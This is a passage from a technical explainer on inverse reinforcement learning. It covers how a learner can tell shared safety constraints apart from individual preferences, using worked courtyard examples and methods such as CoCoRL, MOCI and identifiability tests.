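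TCL fails here because its cost depends only on the current state and action. The blue area is forbidden before the robot reaches green and allowed afterwards, so no fixed cost for entering blue can be right both times. Adding "has reached green" to the state would let TCL represent the rule, but someone would have to know in advance that green mattered. We can learn little from this failure about how TCL separates rewards from constraints, because a residual can only be as good as the total reward it comes from.

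### Leaving the two together

If the split depends so heavily on assumptions, a learner could keep the total reward instead. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that separate machinery for constraints is often unnecessary. For example, when the reward r is known, a standard method searches for a cost c and, for each candidate, a multiplier λ that enforces it. But behaviour depends only on r − λc. If the learner may scale any allowed cost up or down, λ is redundant, and the learner can search directly for a single correction to the reward. This turns constraint inference into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and removes one layer of optimisation.

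Yue and colleagues found that correcting the reward also takes fewer samples than inferring the constraint. But the correction may fail in a new environment, as the penalty did in the detour example near the start.

Merging can fail even in the setting where the learner watched the demonstrations, as it did for the capped demonstrator without noise. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that in some constrained tasks, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has an optimal policy that breaks the constraints. The proof uses tasks in which every permitted policy is random. For example, the groundskeeper might cap crossings at 75% of trips, while the owner of a flower bed beside the detour caps detours at 75%, so always taking the same route breaks one of the rules. A robot that followed the exponential choice rule would mix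 the routes and avoid this problem if its noise parameter matched the demonstrator's.

Reusing the total reward for a new task causes a different problem, because the total includes the old goal. If a robot learned to deliver to the east door, adding a reward for the west door would give it a reason to visit both. When the old reward is known, the learner can subtract it and keep only the correction, but any error in the known reward ends up in the correction. Suppose crossing the grass is worth −1 in total to the demonstrator, who values each of the two saved steps at 1 and dislikes the grass by 3. If the learner values each step at 1.5, it will infer a penalty of 4 instead of 3. A robot with this penalty and the right value for steps would then avoid shortcuts across the grass that save between three and four steps, although the demonstrator would take them.

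When the old reward is unknown, the learner cannot subtract it from the total and has to split the total by some rule like TCL's. Merging is therefore a good choice for a robot that will do the same task in the same place under the same rules. But merging discards the learner's separate beliefs about the reward and the penalty. If the groundskeeper lifted the cap on crossings, only a learner that had kept the joint posterior could calculate how uncertain its predictions had become.

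## Many demonstrators, different rewards, one shared constraint

If only one person avoids a place, the reason could be that person's taste. Taste is a less likely explanation when a courier in a hurry, a dog walker and a tourist with a camera all go around the same patch of grass, because each would need a separate reason to stay off it, whereas a single rule would explain all three. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), which posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks, gives the example of cars that must avoid the scene of an accident, wherever they are going.

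### Averaging out each person's reward

Suppose several people face the same possible ban c. Person i has a dislike θᵢ and provides demonstrations Dᵢ. If the dislikes are independent, the posterior over the ban is

p(c | D) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ [ Σ_θ p(Dᵢ | θ, c) p(θ) ]

The sum in brackets averages over one person's possible dislikes, and the product multiplies these averages together.

In the courtyard with β = 1, a person takes five detours with probability 1 if the patch is banned and 0.374 if it is open, averaged over the three possible dislikes. Each new person who does so therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 1/0.374, or about 2.7, and five such people multiply them by about 137.

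A single person's 25 detours are much weaker evidence, because one strong dislike (θ = 6) explains all of them fairly well. For the same explanation to work for five people, all five would need that dislike, which has a prior probability of only 1 in 243. Starting from even odds, the same number of detours gives these results:

| Who took the 25 detours | Probability of a ban |
|---|---|
| One person, 25 detours | 0.83 |
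| Five people, five each | 0.99 |
| Twenty-five people, one each | 0.999996 |

Extra people also help when demonstrators repeat a route out of habit. If each of the five chose a route once and then stuck to it, the learner has only five choices to learn from, but the probability of a ban is still 0.92, compared with 0.62 for one such person.

For one demonstrator who never makes mistakes, the probability of a ban could not rise above 1/(1 + w), where w is the prior share of dislikes strong enough to produce the detour every time. With N people, the limit becomes

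1 / (1 + wᴺ)

For w = 2/3, this is 0.60 for one person, 0.88 for five and 0.98 for ten.

As the learner becomes more certain of the ban, the detours provide less evidence about each person's dislike. After five detours by one person, the learner's mean estimate of the dislike was 3.66 steps. After five detours by each of five people, it is 3.02 steps for each person, close to the starting estimate of 3.

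### When people share a taste

People who use the same courtyard may have grown up with the same ideas about lawns. If so, their dislikes are correlated, and five of them provide less evidence of a shared constraint than five strangers with unrelated tastes would.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, provide a way to model this. Each demonstrator's reward comes from a population distribution that the learner doesn't know, and the learner has a prior over that distribution too. Their model is *hierarchical*, meaning that it has a prior on a prior. It has no constraints, but adding one is simple. If ψ describes the population's tastes, then

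p(c | D) ∝ p(c) · Σ_ψ p(ψ) Πᵢ [ Σ_θ p(Dᵢ | θ, c) p(θ | ψ) ]

The average over ψ is taken outside the product because everyone belongs to the same population. If one possible value of ψ is a culture in which nobody walks on grass, that one unlikely fact would explain everyone's detours, just as a ban would.

The effect depends on how closely the learner thinks the tastes are related. These are the results for five people who each take five detours:

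| Assumption about the dislikes | Probability of a ban |
|---|---|
| Independent, each value equally likely | 0.99 |
| Unknown mix of the three values, all mixes equally likely | 0.96 |
| Even chance of being identical or independent | 0.90 |
| Identical | 0.83 |

In the bottom row, the gain disappears because five people who share one dislike are equivalent to one person who takes 25 detours. Raising the probability of a ban to 0.95 takes three people if their dislikes are independent and 21 if they are identical.

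Even a small chance that a common culture gives all demonstrators the same dislike prevents certainty about a ban, however many demonstrators are observed. Let s be the prior probability of this shared dislike. If the demonstrators make no mistakes, the probability of a ban approaches 1/(1 + sw) as their number grows. With s = 0.1 and w = 2/3, that limit is 0.94.

Shared mistakes, like shared tastes, can be mistaken for a shared constraint. If a hedge hides the way across the grass, the courier and the tourist will both miss it, so the fact that they both stay off the grass isn't evidence of a rule against crossing it.

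### CoCoRL: safe behaviour without inferred rewards

The hierarchical posterior needs priors over tastes and over how closely they are related. Lindner, Chen and colleagues avoid both priors in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), never infers the rewards. It assumes that all demonstrators stay within the same cost budgets and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

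CoCoRL represents each demonstrator as a point given by their *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature. It treats every weighted average of these points as safe. The averages form the *convex hull* of the points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

For example, suppose the courtyard also has a flower bed. Crossing the grass does one unit of damage, crossing the bed does two, and the groundskeeper tolerates an average of six units per ten trips. If x and y are the average numbers of grass and bed crossings per ten trips, the rule is x + 2y ≤ 6. The learner doesn't know this rule, but it sees three people:

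- One stays on the path, at (0, 0).
- One crosses the grass six times, at (6, 0).
- One crosses the grass twice and the bed twice, at (2, 2).

The hull is the triangle with these three corners. Everything inside it is safe because each person does at most six units of damage on average, so any mixture of their habits does too. This reasoning works for any weights and any number of budgets, and the learner doesn't need to know either. The demonstrators don't have to be good at their tasks, as long as they are safe.

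A standard geometry program finds the sides of the triangle, which are y ≥ 0, y ≤ x and x + 2y ≤ 6. CoCoRL turns each side into a cost budget and gives these budgets, with any new reward, to an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. The constraint x + 2y ≤ 6 is the groundskeeper's rule, and y ≥ 0 is true of any count. But y ≤ x, which forbids crossing the bed more often than the grass, appears only because CoCoRL had data from just three people.

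CoCoRL's output is a set of safe behaviours without probabilities. If the demonstrators are also optimal for rewards that are weighted sums of the features, Lindner and colleagues show that the learner can identify some behaviours as definitely unsafe:

| Grass and bed crossings | True damage | Learner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 6 | Safe |
| (0, 2) | 4 | Undecided |
| (0, 4) | 8 | Unsafe |

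The point (4, 1) is halfway between (6, 0) and (2, 2). The point (0, 4) must be unsafe because (2, 2) is itself a mixture of half (0, 4), a third (6, 0) and a sixth (0, 0). The person at (2, 2) likes their own habit at least as much as the other two people's habits, and strictly more than at least one of them, unless they are indifferent among all three. Otherwise, the mixture can equal their own habit in value only if (0, 4) is better than their own habit, so they would have chosen (0, 4) if the rules had allowed it.

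### What CoCoRL guarantees

The safety guarantee requires features whose averages can express the rule. If the rule were "never cross the grass twice in one day", average crossings could not express it, and a mixture of safe habits might break it. The guarantee also requires every demonstrator to be safe, because a rule-breaker at (0, 5) would extend the hull well beyond six units of damage. When the learner estimates feature expectations from recorded trajectories, safety holds only approximately and with high probability.

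Lindner and colleagues also prove that nobody can enlarge the hull without giving up the guarantee. For any behaviour outside it, some rewards and budgets would make all the demonstrators optimal and that behaviour unsafe. For instance, the groundskeeper's rule could be y ≤ x, and the three people would have behaved the same way.

A small hull is safe but may exclude the best behaviour for a new task. Under the true rule, someone who wants only to cross the flower bed could cross it three times per ten trips. Inside the triangle, they can cross it only twice and must also cross the grass twice. A fourth demonstrator at (0, 3) would extend the hull to the whole true safe set.

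The hull eventually contains a best safe behaviour for almost every new task if demonstrators are exactly optimal, rewards are linear in the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. In the courtyard, the true safe set has corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3). If tastes favour each corner equally often, the chance that the next task needs an unseen corner is 4% after eight demonstrators. The paper's general bound, which allows for rarer tastes, requires 244 demonstrators to guarantee a chance of at most 5%. The number of corners can also grow very quickly with the number of features.

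### Why a shared penalty can fail

Inverse reinforcement learning cannot always replace the constraint with a penalty that all the demonstrators share. Lindner and colleagues prove that such a penalty may not exist, even if the learner knows every reward. Suppose the rules let each person take either of two routes for at most half of their trips, so everyone has to split their trips evenly. One person values the routes equally, and another values the second route 1 more than the first. Without noise, an even split is optimal only when the two routes are worth the same after penalties, so the second route's penalty would have to equal the first's for one person and exceed it by 1 for the other.

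The same conflict appears with noisy demonstrators and the earlier 75% cap on crossing the grass. The penalty that reproduces the cap depends on how much a person wants to cross:

| Reward gap for crossing | Penalty needed | Crossing rate with a penalty of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 5 | 3.90 | 98% |

A penalty set for the person with the middle gap makes people with smaller gaps too cautious and lets people with larger gaps break the cap. A budget holds everyone to the same cap, however much they want to cross.

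### Tests on grids and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells. Four cost budgets discouraged the agent from visiting ten cells. They ran each experiment with 100 random seeds and compared CoCoRL with three baselines based on inverse reinforcement learning. The first averaged the demonstrators' inferred rewards, the second inferred a shared penalty alongside separate rewards, and the third inferred a shared penalty given the true rewards.

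CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached the highest a safe policy could achieve as demonstrations accumulated. None of the three baselines reliably learned safe policies, even the one that was given the rewards. CoCoRL's policies also stayed safe when the goals moved, and when the researchers trained it on a grid where 20% of actions were random and tested it on a grid with no random actions.

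A fourth baseline stored the demonstrators' policies and replayed whichever earned the most under the new reward. On these grids, it did exactly as well as CoCoRL while the dynamics stayed the same, because a linear reward over a hull is highest at a corner, and every corner corresponds to a demonstrator. When the dynamics changed, the old policies no longer produced the same behaviour, and the baseline became unsafe.

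The second test used a simulated road junction where cars could turn left, turn right or go straight on. Drivers had different destinations and different preferences about speed and heading, but shared four budgets:

| Event | Largest permitted average |
|---|---|
| Speeding | 0.2 |
| Driving too close to another car | 0.2 |
| Collision | 0.05 |
| Leaving the road | 0.1 |

With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL produced policies that were safe and high in reward. It also learned to go straight on safely from drivers who only turned left or right, and it stayed safe when the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive. Crashes also reduced the reward, and the policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided them, but these policies broke the speed and distance limits, much more often when the task changed.

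Two details make the driving results less impressive. When the optimiser could not find a policy inside the hull, the experiments used a controller that stops before the junction and earns no reward, so some of CoCoRL's safety record comes from cars that don't move. Each setting also had only five random seeds.

The other detail is that the researchers computed the hull using only the four features in the table, leaving out destination, speed and heading. This is why a learner that had seen only turns could go straight on. If they had included a feature for going straight on, all the demonstrations would have scored zero on it, and the hull would have excluded going straight. As in transferable constraint learning, the features chosen in advance determined what could count as a constraint. Lindner and colleagues say that CoCoRL also works with all the features, but needs more, and more varied,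 demonstrations to learn that the other features are safe.

### Known rewards and a smaller class of constraints

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that CoCoRL treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. They argue that a learner limited to mixtures of old behaviour can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. In the flower bed example, CoCoRL refuses (0, 2) even though (0, 2) does only four units of damage. But the objection is too strong when the constraint features are few and well chosen, as going straight on at the junction shows. Permitting (0, 2) still requires an assumption that CoCoRL doesn't make.

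Kim and colleagues assume that the learner is given each task's reward and that the constraint belongs to a restricted class. In the courtyard, suppose the learner is given that the people at (6, 0) and (2, 2) would both have crossed more often if they could, and that there is only one linear budget. Both people must then be on its boundary, and the only line through their points is x + 2y = 6. The learner therefore recovers the rule exactly and permits (0, 2).

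This argument depends on knowing the rewards. If the person at (2, 2) wanted no more than two crossings of each kind, the true budget could be looser, and the line through the two points would forbid harmless behaviour.

The method follows the usual procedure for a known reward, alternating between finding the best policies under the current constraint and updating that constraint. Each update chooses the constraint from the allowed class that best separates these policies from the demonstrators across all tasks combined.

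The method returns a single constraint but gives each task its own multiplier, so the penalties of 0.90 and 3.90 can both come from the same cost on crossing. Kim and colleagues point out that the proof against a shared penalty therefore doesn't apply to their method.

Their guarantee of exact recovery requires as many different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must prevent each of them from getting a higher reward. A 36-cell grid with four actions would need 144 demonstrators. They consider this condition too strong for realistic problems and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, the learned policies are on average nearly as safe as the demonstrators and get nearly as much reward, though they could still seriously violate the constraint on a rare task. The number of tasks required grows only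 with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

In their main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten goals in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for each step inside one, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. It recovered approximately the whole maze from demonstrations for all ten goals, but when given demonstrations for only one goal, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint separately for each goal and combining the ten results also failed, whether the researchers averaged them or took the maximum. The learner has to consider all the tasks at once because a route missing from one task's demonstrations may be the normal path for another.

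These methods may also recover a larger set than the failures the demonstrators wanted to avoid. According to *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Qadri and colleagues proved that an ideal version of Kim and colleagues' method learns the *backward reachable set*, which contains every state from which failure is unavoidable in the worst case. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. Its safe drivers never get closer than that to a wall at that speed, so the learner forbids being within 50 metres of a wall at that speed. This is right for that car, but a car with brakes twice as good needs only 25 metres, and one with worse brakes needs more than 50.

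According to the same paper, if demonstrators depart from the behaviour the learner predicts for reasons other than safety, the learner adds the safe states they skipped to the constraint, which makes it too conservative. In the courtyard, a learner would make this mistake if it failed to account for people's dislike of walking on grass. More demonstrators would not correct it if they all disliked the grass.

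### Fitting several tastes and one set of bans

Shah and colleagues drop the assumption of known rewards and try to learn the tastes and the bans together. Their method, MOCI (Multi-Objective Constraint Inference), assumes that there are K types of demonstrator and that the same hard constraints apply to all of them. The learner is told K but not who belongs to which type. If mₖ is the share of type k, the probability of a trajectory is

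p(ξ) = Σₖ mₖ p(ξ | θₖ, c)

MOCI estimates how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type, then updates each type's share and fits its reward weights to its likely trajectories. It then adds bans on unvisited states with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's, scoring each ban by the fit to all the trajectories. It repeats this cycle until the fit settles, and returns a single estimate of the reward weights and bans.

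MOCI was tested on small grids with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. Ten trajectories came from agents that liked grass and ten from agents that liked rocks, and neither type could enter the water. MOCI learned which terrain each type liked and correctly identified the water cells as forbidden, but in one illustrated 6-by-6 example it also marked several harmless cells as forbidden that no agent had visited.

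On a 5-by-5 grid, the method's mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for a neural-network method, both of which assume a single known reward. If each cell is either right or wrong, an error of 0.027 means about two thirds of a cell is wrong on average, and 0.25 means about six cells are wrong.

Separating the two types seems to have contributed little to this. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with K = 1, so that one set of weights had to describe everyone:

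| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred bans that were real | 86% | 87% |
| Share of real bans found | 94% | 96% |
| Average log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |

The differences in constraint recovery are small compared with the variation between the 50 runs. The log-likelihood improved systematically, but only enough to make the 20 trajectories together about 1.9 times as probable, which is a small gain for a model with a second full set of weights.

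MOCI also loses the main advantage of having several demonstrators, because it fits each type's reward weights instead of averaging over them. In the hierarchical posterior with independent dislikes, everyone disliking the same thing is an unlikely coincidence, but MOCI can give every type a strong dislike without penalty. Since nobody ever enters the water, each update lowers its weight for both types until the bans are in place. With unlimited updates, a dislike would fully explain the avoidance, and a ban would add nothing. Whether MOCI bans the water therefore depends on how far the weights have moved when it starts searching for bans. In the reported example, it banned the water and also gave it a negative weight for each type.

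Shah and colleagues call adjusting the stopping threshold arguably the most critical step. They warn that if it is too low, the method can mistake a place the demonstrators merely disliked for a forbidden one. With one type of demonstrator, a ban that would stop a share q of trajectories improves the average log-likelihood by −log(1 − q). At the lowest threshold they tested, 0.01, the method therefore accepts a ban on a cell that only 1% of trajectories would otherwise cross. At the highest, 2, that share must be at least 86%, and this threshold gave the fewest false bans.

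They divide the improvement by the number of trajectories so that one threshold works for datasets of any size. As a result, a ban that improves the fit by a given amount per trajectory gets the same test result whether five people or five hundred avoided the cell. In the posterior, by contrast, each extra person with independent tastes who avoided the cell would have multiplied the odds of the ban.

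## Which further evidence separates a constraint from a preference

Watching people with different tastes can help separate a ban from a dislike. Other observations can too, but only if their probabilities differ under the two explanations. Another detour in the courtyard hardly helps, because its probability is 1 under a ban and 0.98 under a strong dislike. To distinguish them faster, the learner has to see the demonstrator under different conditions or get information from another source.

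### Raising the stake

Suppose that after watching the five detours, the learner assigns a probability of 0.73 to the grass being banned. Builders then close part of the paved path, so that crossing the grass saves seven steps instead of two. The demonstrator still goes around if the grass is banned, but if it is open, even someone with a dislike of 6 would cross on 73% of trips.

The learner can compare this trip with other possible observations by measuring its uncertainty in bits:

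H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 at even odds and 0 when the learner is certain. After the five detours, it is 0.84 bits for the ban. The *information gain* from one more trip is this uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the trip. Let p be the current probability of a ban. The probability that the demonstrator crosses at stake d is

x = Σ p(θ, c = 0 | D) σ(d − θ)

where the sum runs over θ. A crossing rules out the ban and reduces the uncertainty to zero. A detour raises the probability of the ban to p/(1 − x) by Bayes' rule, because a ban predicts a detour with certainty. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

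gain = H(p) − (1 − x) H(p / (1 − x))

These are the results for one trip:

| Stake | Probability of a crossing | Probability of a ban after a detour | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.994 | 0.81 |

One trip at a stake of 7 provides about 16 times as much evidence as one at a stake of 2. Three detours in a row at a stake of 7 would raise the probability of a ban to 0.994, whereas at a stake of 2 the learner needed 102 detours to reach 0.95.

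The formula for x uses the joint posterior. A learner that stored only the marginals would calculate an expected gain of 0.17 bits from another trip at a stake of 2, five times the correct figure, and might observe more such trips for little information.

A reliable demonstrator's detour is also much more informative at the higher stake. With β = 5, the five original detours left the probability of a ban at 0.60, and more detours at the original stake would have raised it very slowly. A single detour at a stake of 7 raises it to 0.998, because a reliable person with a dislike of 6 would almost certainly have crossed the patch if that were allowed. Closing the path also forces the demonstrator to choose a route again, so an old habit is a less likely explanation for the detour.

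These trips reveal little about how strong a person's dislike is. With β = 1, a crossing at a stake of 7 rules out the ban but leaves a dislike of 6 about three times as probable as a dislike of 3. The learner should next watch a trip at a stake of about 4.5 to separate those two, because a person with a dislike of 6 would cross 18% of the time and a person with a dislike of 3 would cross 82% of the time.

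### Where a higher stake stops helping

The stake needed to distinguish a ban from a dislike depends on how strong a dislike the learner considers possible. If the prior includes θ = 20, the probability of a ban is 0.65 after the five detours, and the information gain from a trip at a stake of 7 falls to 0.25 bits. No number of detours at that stake would raise the probability above 0.80, but one detour at a stake of 25 would raise it to 0.998.

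Raising the stake can't separate a dislike from a fine, since both subtract a fixed amount from the value of crossing the grass. Someone whose dislike is worth 5 steps and someone who expects a fine worth 5 steps will start crossing at about the same stake. A learner that considers only hard bans would wrongly infer from the second person's crossing that there was no rule.

The test also assumes that only the stake changes. In the example of the neighbour and the park, heavy rain makes the long way home less pleasant, but it may also make the path through the park muddy. If she still goes around, she may be avoiding the mud.

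For a cap on crossings, lowering the stake can be more useful than raising it. Take the demonstrator whose true reward gap is 2 and who may cross on at most 75% of trips. The learner knows neither number, so the observed rate of 75% leaves it with the L-shaped set of gaps and caps. It then sees one further rate at a different stake:

| Change in stake | New crossing rate | Original gap | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
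| One step more | 75% | At least 1.10 | 75% |
| One and a half steps less | 62% | 2.00 | 75% |

In the first row, taste alone would have raised the rate to at least 89%, so a cap must be holding it down. In the second row, the rate has dropped below 75%, so the cap no longer affects it and the learner can read the gap directly from the rate. The learner can then work out that, without the cap, this person would have crossed on 88% of trips at the original stake.

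### Different dynamics and different patience

A longer detour changes the dynamics because the same action now leads somewhere else, though the penalty for each step is still 1. Cao and colleagues' result on two environments also applies when the dynamics are the same but the demonstrators discount the future differently.

Demonstrators with different discount factors help because potential shaping depends on γ. The shaping terms at the bakery corner, −9 on the way and +10 on arrival, cancelled out only because γ was 0.9. For a less patient neighbour with γ = 0.5, the later 10 is worth 5, so the same shaped reward would make the corner worse by 4. If she shows no reluctance to go there, the learner can rule out that shaping term.

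Cao and colleagues require the two tasks to be *value-distinguishing*, which means that no non-constant shaping term in one task equals a non-constant shaping term in the other. Then either exactly one reward fits both demonstrators, up to a constant, or none does. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run:

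rank [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, and E and P mean the same as in the earlier rank test. Requiring both demonstrators to share one reward must remove all the freedom that shaping leaves except a single constant.

The test is sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics, so Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin that grows with those errors. On a grid of 100 cells, they compared two demonstrators, one with a 20% chance of having each move replaced by a random one and the other with a 40% chance. The test succeeded, and the learner recovered the reward up to a constant. The same happened when the demonstrators had the same dynamics and differed only in their discount factors.

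Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the full reward when part of the state is unaffected by anyone's actions. If the state includes the weather, for example, a bonus for every sunny day changes no decision. The reward in their simulation of a windy grid was unidentifiable for this reason, but after the learner had watched four demonstrators in different winds, every reward that fit the demonstrations also produced the best policy in new winds. A learner can therefore sometimes predict behaviour well without identifying the reward.

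Restricting the reward to a few features can also help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two environments were enough to recover it exactly.

The discount factors also have to be right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests two demonstrators with unknown discount factors in a small simulated task. For every pair of discount factors tried, some reward reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards did poorly on new tasks.

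Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. If it can set the dynamics freely, it needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as behaviour can reveal. If it must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time is close to optimal. Their learner infers only rewards, so it does not select experiments for their ability to expose a ban. In the courtyard, a joint learner would score each experiment by what it revealed about θ and c together, and might choose a stake of 7 first and 4.5 later.

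These results all recover a reward, but they generally don't separate it into a preference and a constraint. If a fine applies in both environments, the learner recovers the reward with the fine already subtracted. Under a hard ban, Cao and colleagues' formula is undefined for the banned action, because it uses the logarithm of the action's probability, which is zero.

A cost budget is easier to detect, because its multiplier usually changes with the environment. The merged reward then changes too, so a single reward may not fit both demonstrators. This would be evidence of a constraint, although the demonstrators could also have different preferences. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest learning from demonstrators who face different dynamics and different constraints, but leave this to future work. If this approach recovered the reward up to a constant, it would also meet their condition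 for transfer.

### Lifting the rule

Changing the rule is the most direct way to separate a fine from a dislike. Suppose someone dislikes the grass by 1 and expects a fine worth 1. Crossing saves two steps, so the two routes are equally good and they cross on half of all trips. When the groundskeeper abolishes the fine, crossing becomes better than the other route by 1, and the crossing rate rises to 73%. We can then infer the dislike from the new rate and the fine from the change in log-odds.

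The learner would estimate the fine as 1.0, with a standard error of about 0.43 given 50 trips in each period and about 0.21 given 200 in each.

Raising a cap without removing it may be enough. If the groundskeeper raises the cap to 85%, the demonstrator with a gap of 2 will cross on 85% of trips, so the learner knows only that the gap is at least 1.73. If the groundskeeper raises it to 95%, the demonstrator will cross on only 88% of trips, and the learner can calculate the gap exactly. Lowering the cap would reveal nothing new about the demonstrator's taste.

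The learner should check that the demonstrator knows about the change. If the park starts leaving its gate open at night but the neighbour hasn't heard, she will keep going around, and the learner would take her route as evidence that she dislikes the park. A long-standing rule may also have shaped people's preferences, so the walks that Scobee and Sastry recorded before placing their obstacle are safer evidence than walks recorded just after a rule ends.

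### Asking, and watching who gets into trouble

The learner could also ask the groundskeeper whether there is a ban. Suppose his answer is right 95% of the time in either case. After the five detours, a "yes" raises the probability of a ban from 0.73 to 0.98, and a "no" lowers it to 0.12. The expected information gain is 0.59 bits, slightly more than from a trip at a stake of 7.

Asking the demonstrator about taste is much less useful for detecting a ban. Even a perfect answer gives only 0.19 bits about the ban on average. "I don't mind grass at all" would almost prove that there is a ban, but "I hate it" would leave the probability of a ban at 0.52. Mutual information is symmetric, so a perfect answer about the ban also gives 0.19 bits about taste on average.

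The demonstrator and the groundskeeper may honestly give different answers about whether crossing the patch is banned. A demonstrator who wrongly believes it is banned will behave exactly as if it were. Asking the demonstrator can therefore explain the detours, but finding out whether a robot may cross requires asking the groundskeeper. If the demonstrator is mistaken, a learner that treats their belief as the actual rule will learn a constraint that doesn't exist.

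In some settings, the learner can check a record of which options people had instead of relying on memory. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) describe economists who used this kind of evidence. One study of vending machines used regular inventory checks, which show when a snack was sold out. Others used surveys of which brands shoppers had heard of.

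Seeing someone break a rule is useful if the learner also sees what happens next. A single crossing rules out a ban that nobody ever breaks, but people occasionally break most real rules. Suppose people who cross get told off 30% of the time where there is a rule and 1% of the time where there isn't. Leaving aside what the crossing itself suggests, a telling-off multiplies the odds of a rule by 30 and raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.99. A crossing without a telling-off lowers it only to 0.65, though three in a row would bring it just below one half.

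A sanction can also show how large the penalty is, which rankings of trajectories alone couldn't do. If a walker crosses half the time at a stake of 2, the dislike and the expected fine must add up to 2. Suppose the learner finds out that the fine is worth 10 steps and wardens catch 15% of crossers. The expected fine is then 1.5 steps, which leaves a dislike of 0.5. This works only if the walker judges the risk realistically. A walker who thinks wardens never come expects no fine, and so must dislike the grass by 2.

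### Options that nobody could choose

Economists face almost the same problem when they study what people buy. They call the options a person can choose from the *choice set*. If they can't observe it, they can't tell whether a shopper rejected a product or never had the chance to buy it. Someone with only one option reveals nothing about their preferences, and neither does a demonstrator who stays off the grass because it is banned.

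Sometimes a choice is so odd that no plausible preference explains it. Barseghyan and colleagues studied how 111,890 households chose their car insurance deductible, the amount a household pays towards a claim before the insurer pays the rest. The options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. For every household, moving from $100 to $200 lowered the price of the insurance by the same amount as moving from $200 to $250.

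Let s be that saving and μ the probability that a household makes a claim. A household that cares only about average cost prefers $200 to $100 if 100μ is less than s, and prefers $200 to $250 if 50μ is more than s. These conditions can't both hold, so either $100 or $250 is always better than $200. Realistic risk aversion changes this for almost no households. Yet 15.2% of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined.

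The choice makes sense if the better option was missing from the household's choice set, perhaps because an agent never quoted it. Barseghyan and colleagues conclude that at least 76% of households must not have had all five options or must not have considered them all. They don't assume that choice sets are independent of preferences, and their method gives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate.

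This conclusion still depends on which preferences the model allows. A household that liked the number 200 would also choose that deductible, and only the model's assumptions about preferences rule this out. The method also can't tell whether the insurer never offered an option or the household ignored it. A robot would need to know which, because only the first case limits what it can do.

### A variable that changes only what is available

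The more general approach is to find one variable that affects what is available but not what people want, and another that does the reverse. Economists call the assumption that a variable affects only one of the two an *exclusion restriction*. Barseghyan and colleagues cite a study of English patients, who choose a hospital from a list their doctor draws up. The study assumes that distance affects which hospitals the doctor lists but not which the patient prefers, while waiting times affect the patient's preference but not the list.

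The park gate can show how this works. Suppose the keeper sometimes locks it, the learner can't see whether it is locked, and the neighbour walks through the park if it is open and she wants to. The learner knows which evenings the keeper works and when it rains, and counts how often she takes the path:

| | Dry evening | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper on duty | 10% | 18% |
| Keeper away | 50% | 90% |

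If rain affects only what she wants and the keeper's rota affects only the gate, each entry is the probability that the gate is open multiplied by the probability that she wants to use the path. Rain raises the rate by a factor of 1.8 in both rows, and the keeper lowers it by a factor of 5 in both columns.

If the gate is always open when the keeper is away, the bottom row shows her preferences directly: she wants the path on 50% of dry evenings and 90% of wet ones. The gate must then be open on 20% of evenings when the keeper is there. Without that assumption, the learner still gets narrow limits. She can't want the path on more than 100% of wet evenings, so the gate must be open on at least 90% of evenings when the keeper is away and on 18% to 20% of evenings when the keeper is there.

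### How the restriction fails

If the neighbour dislikes meeting the keeper and is half as likely to use the open path when he is on duty, the gate would have to be open on 40% of his evenings, not 20%, to produce the same table. More counts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both explanations fit the data equally well. The learner needs an outside reason to believe that the rota doesn't affect her preferences.

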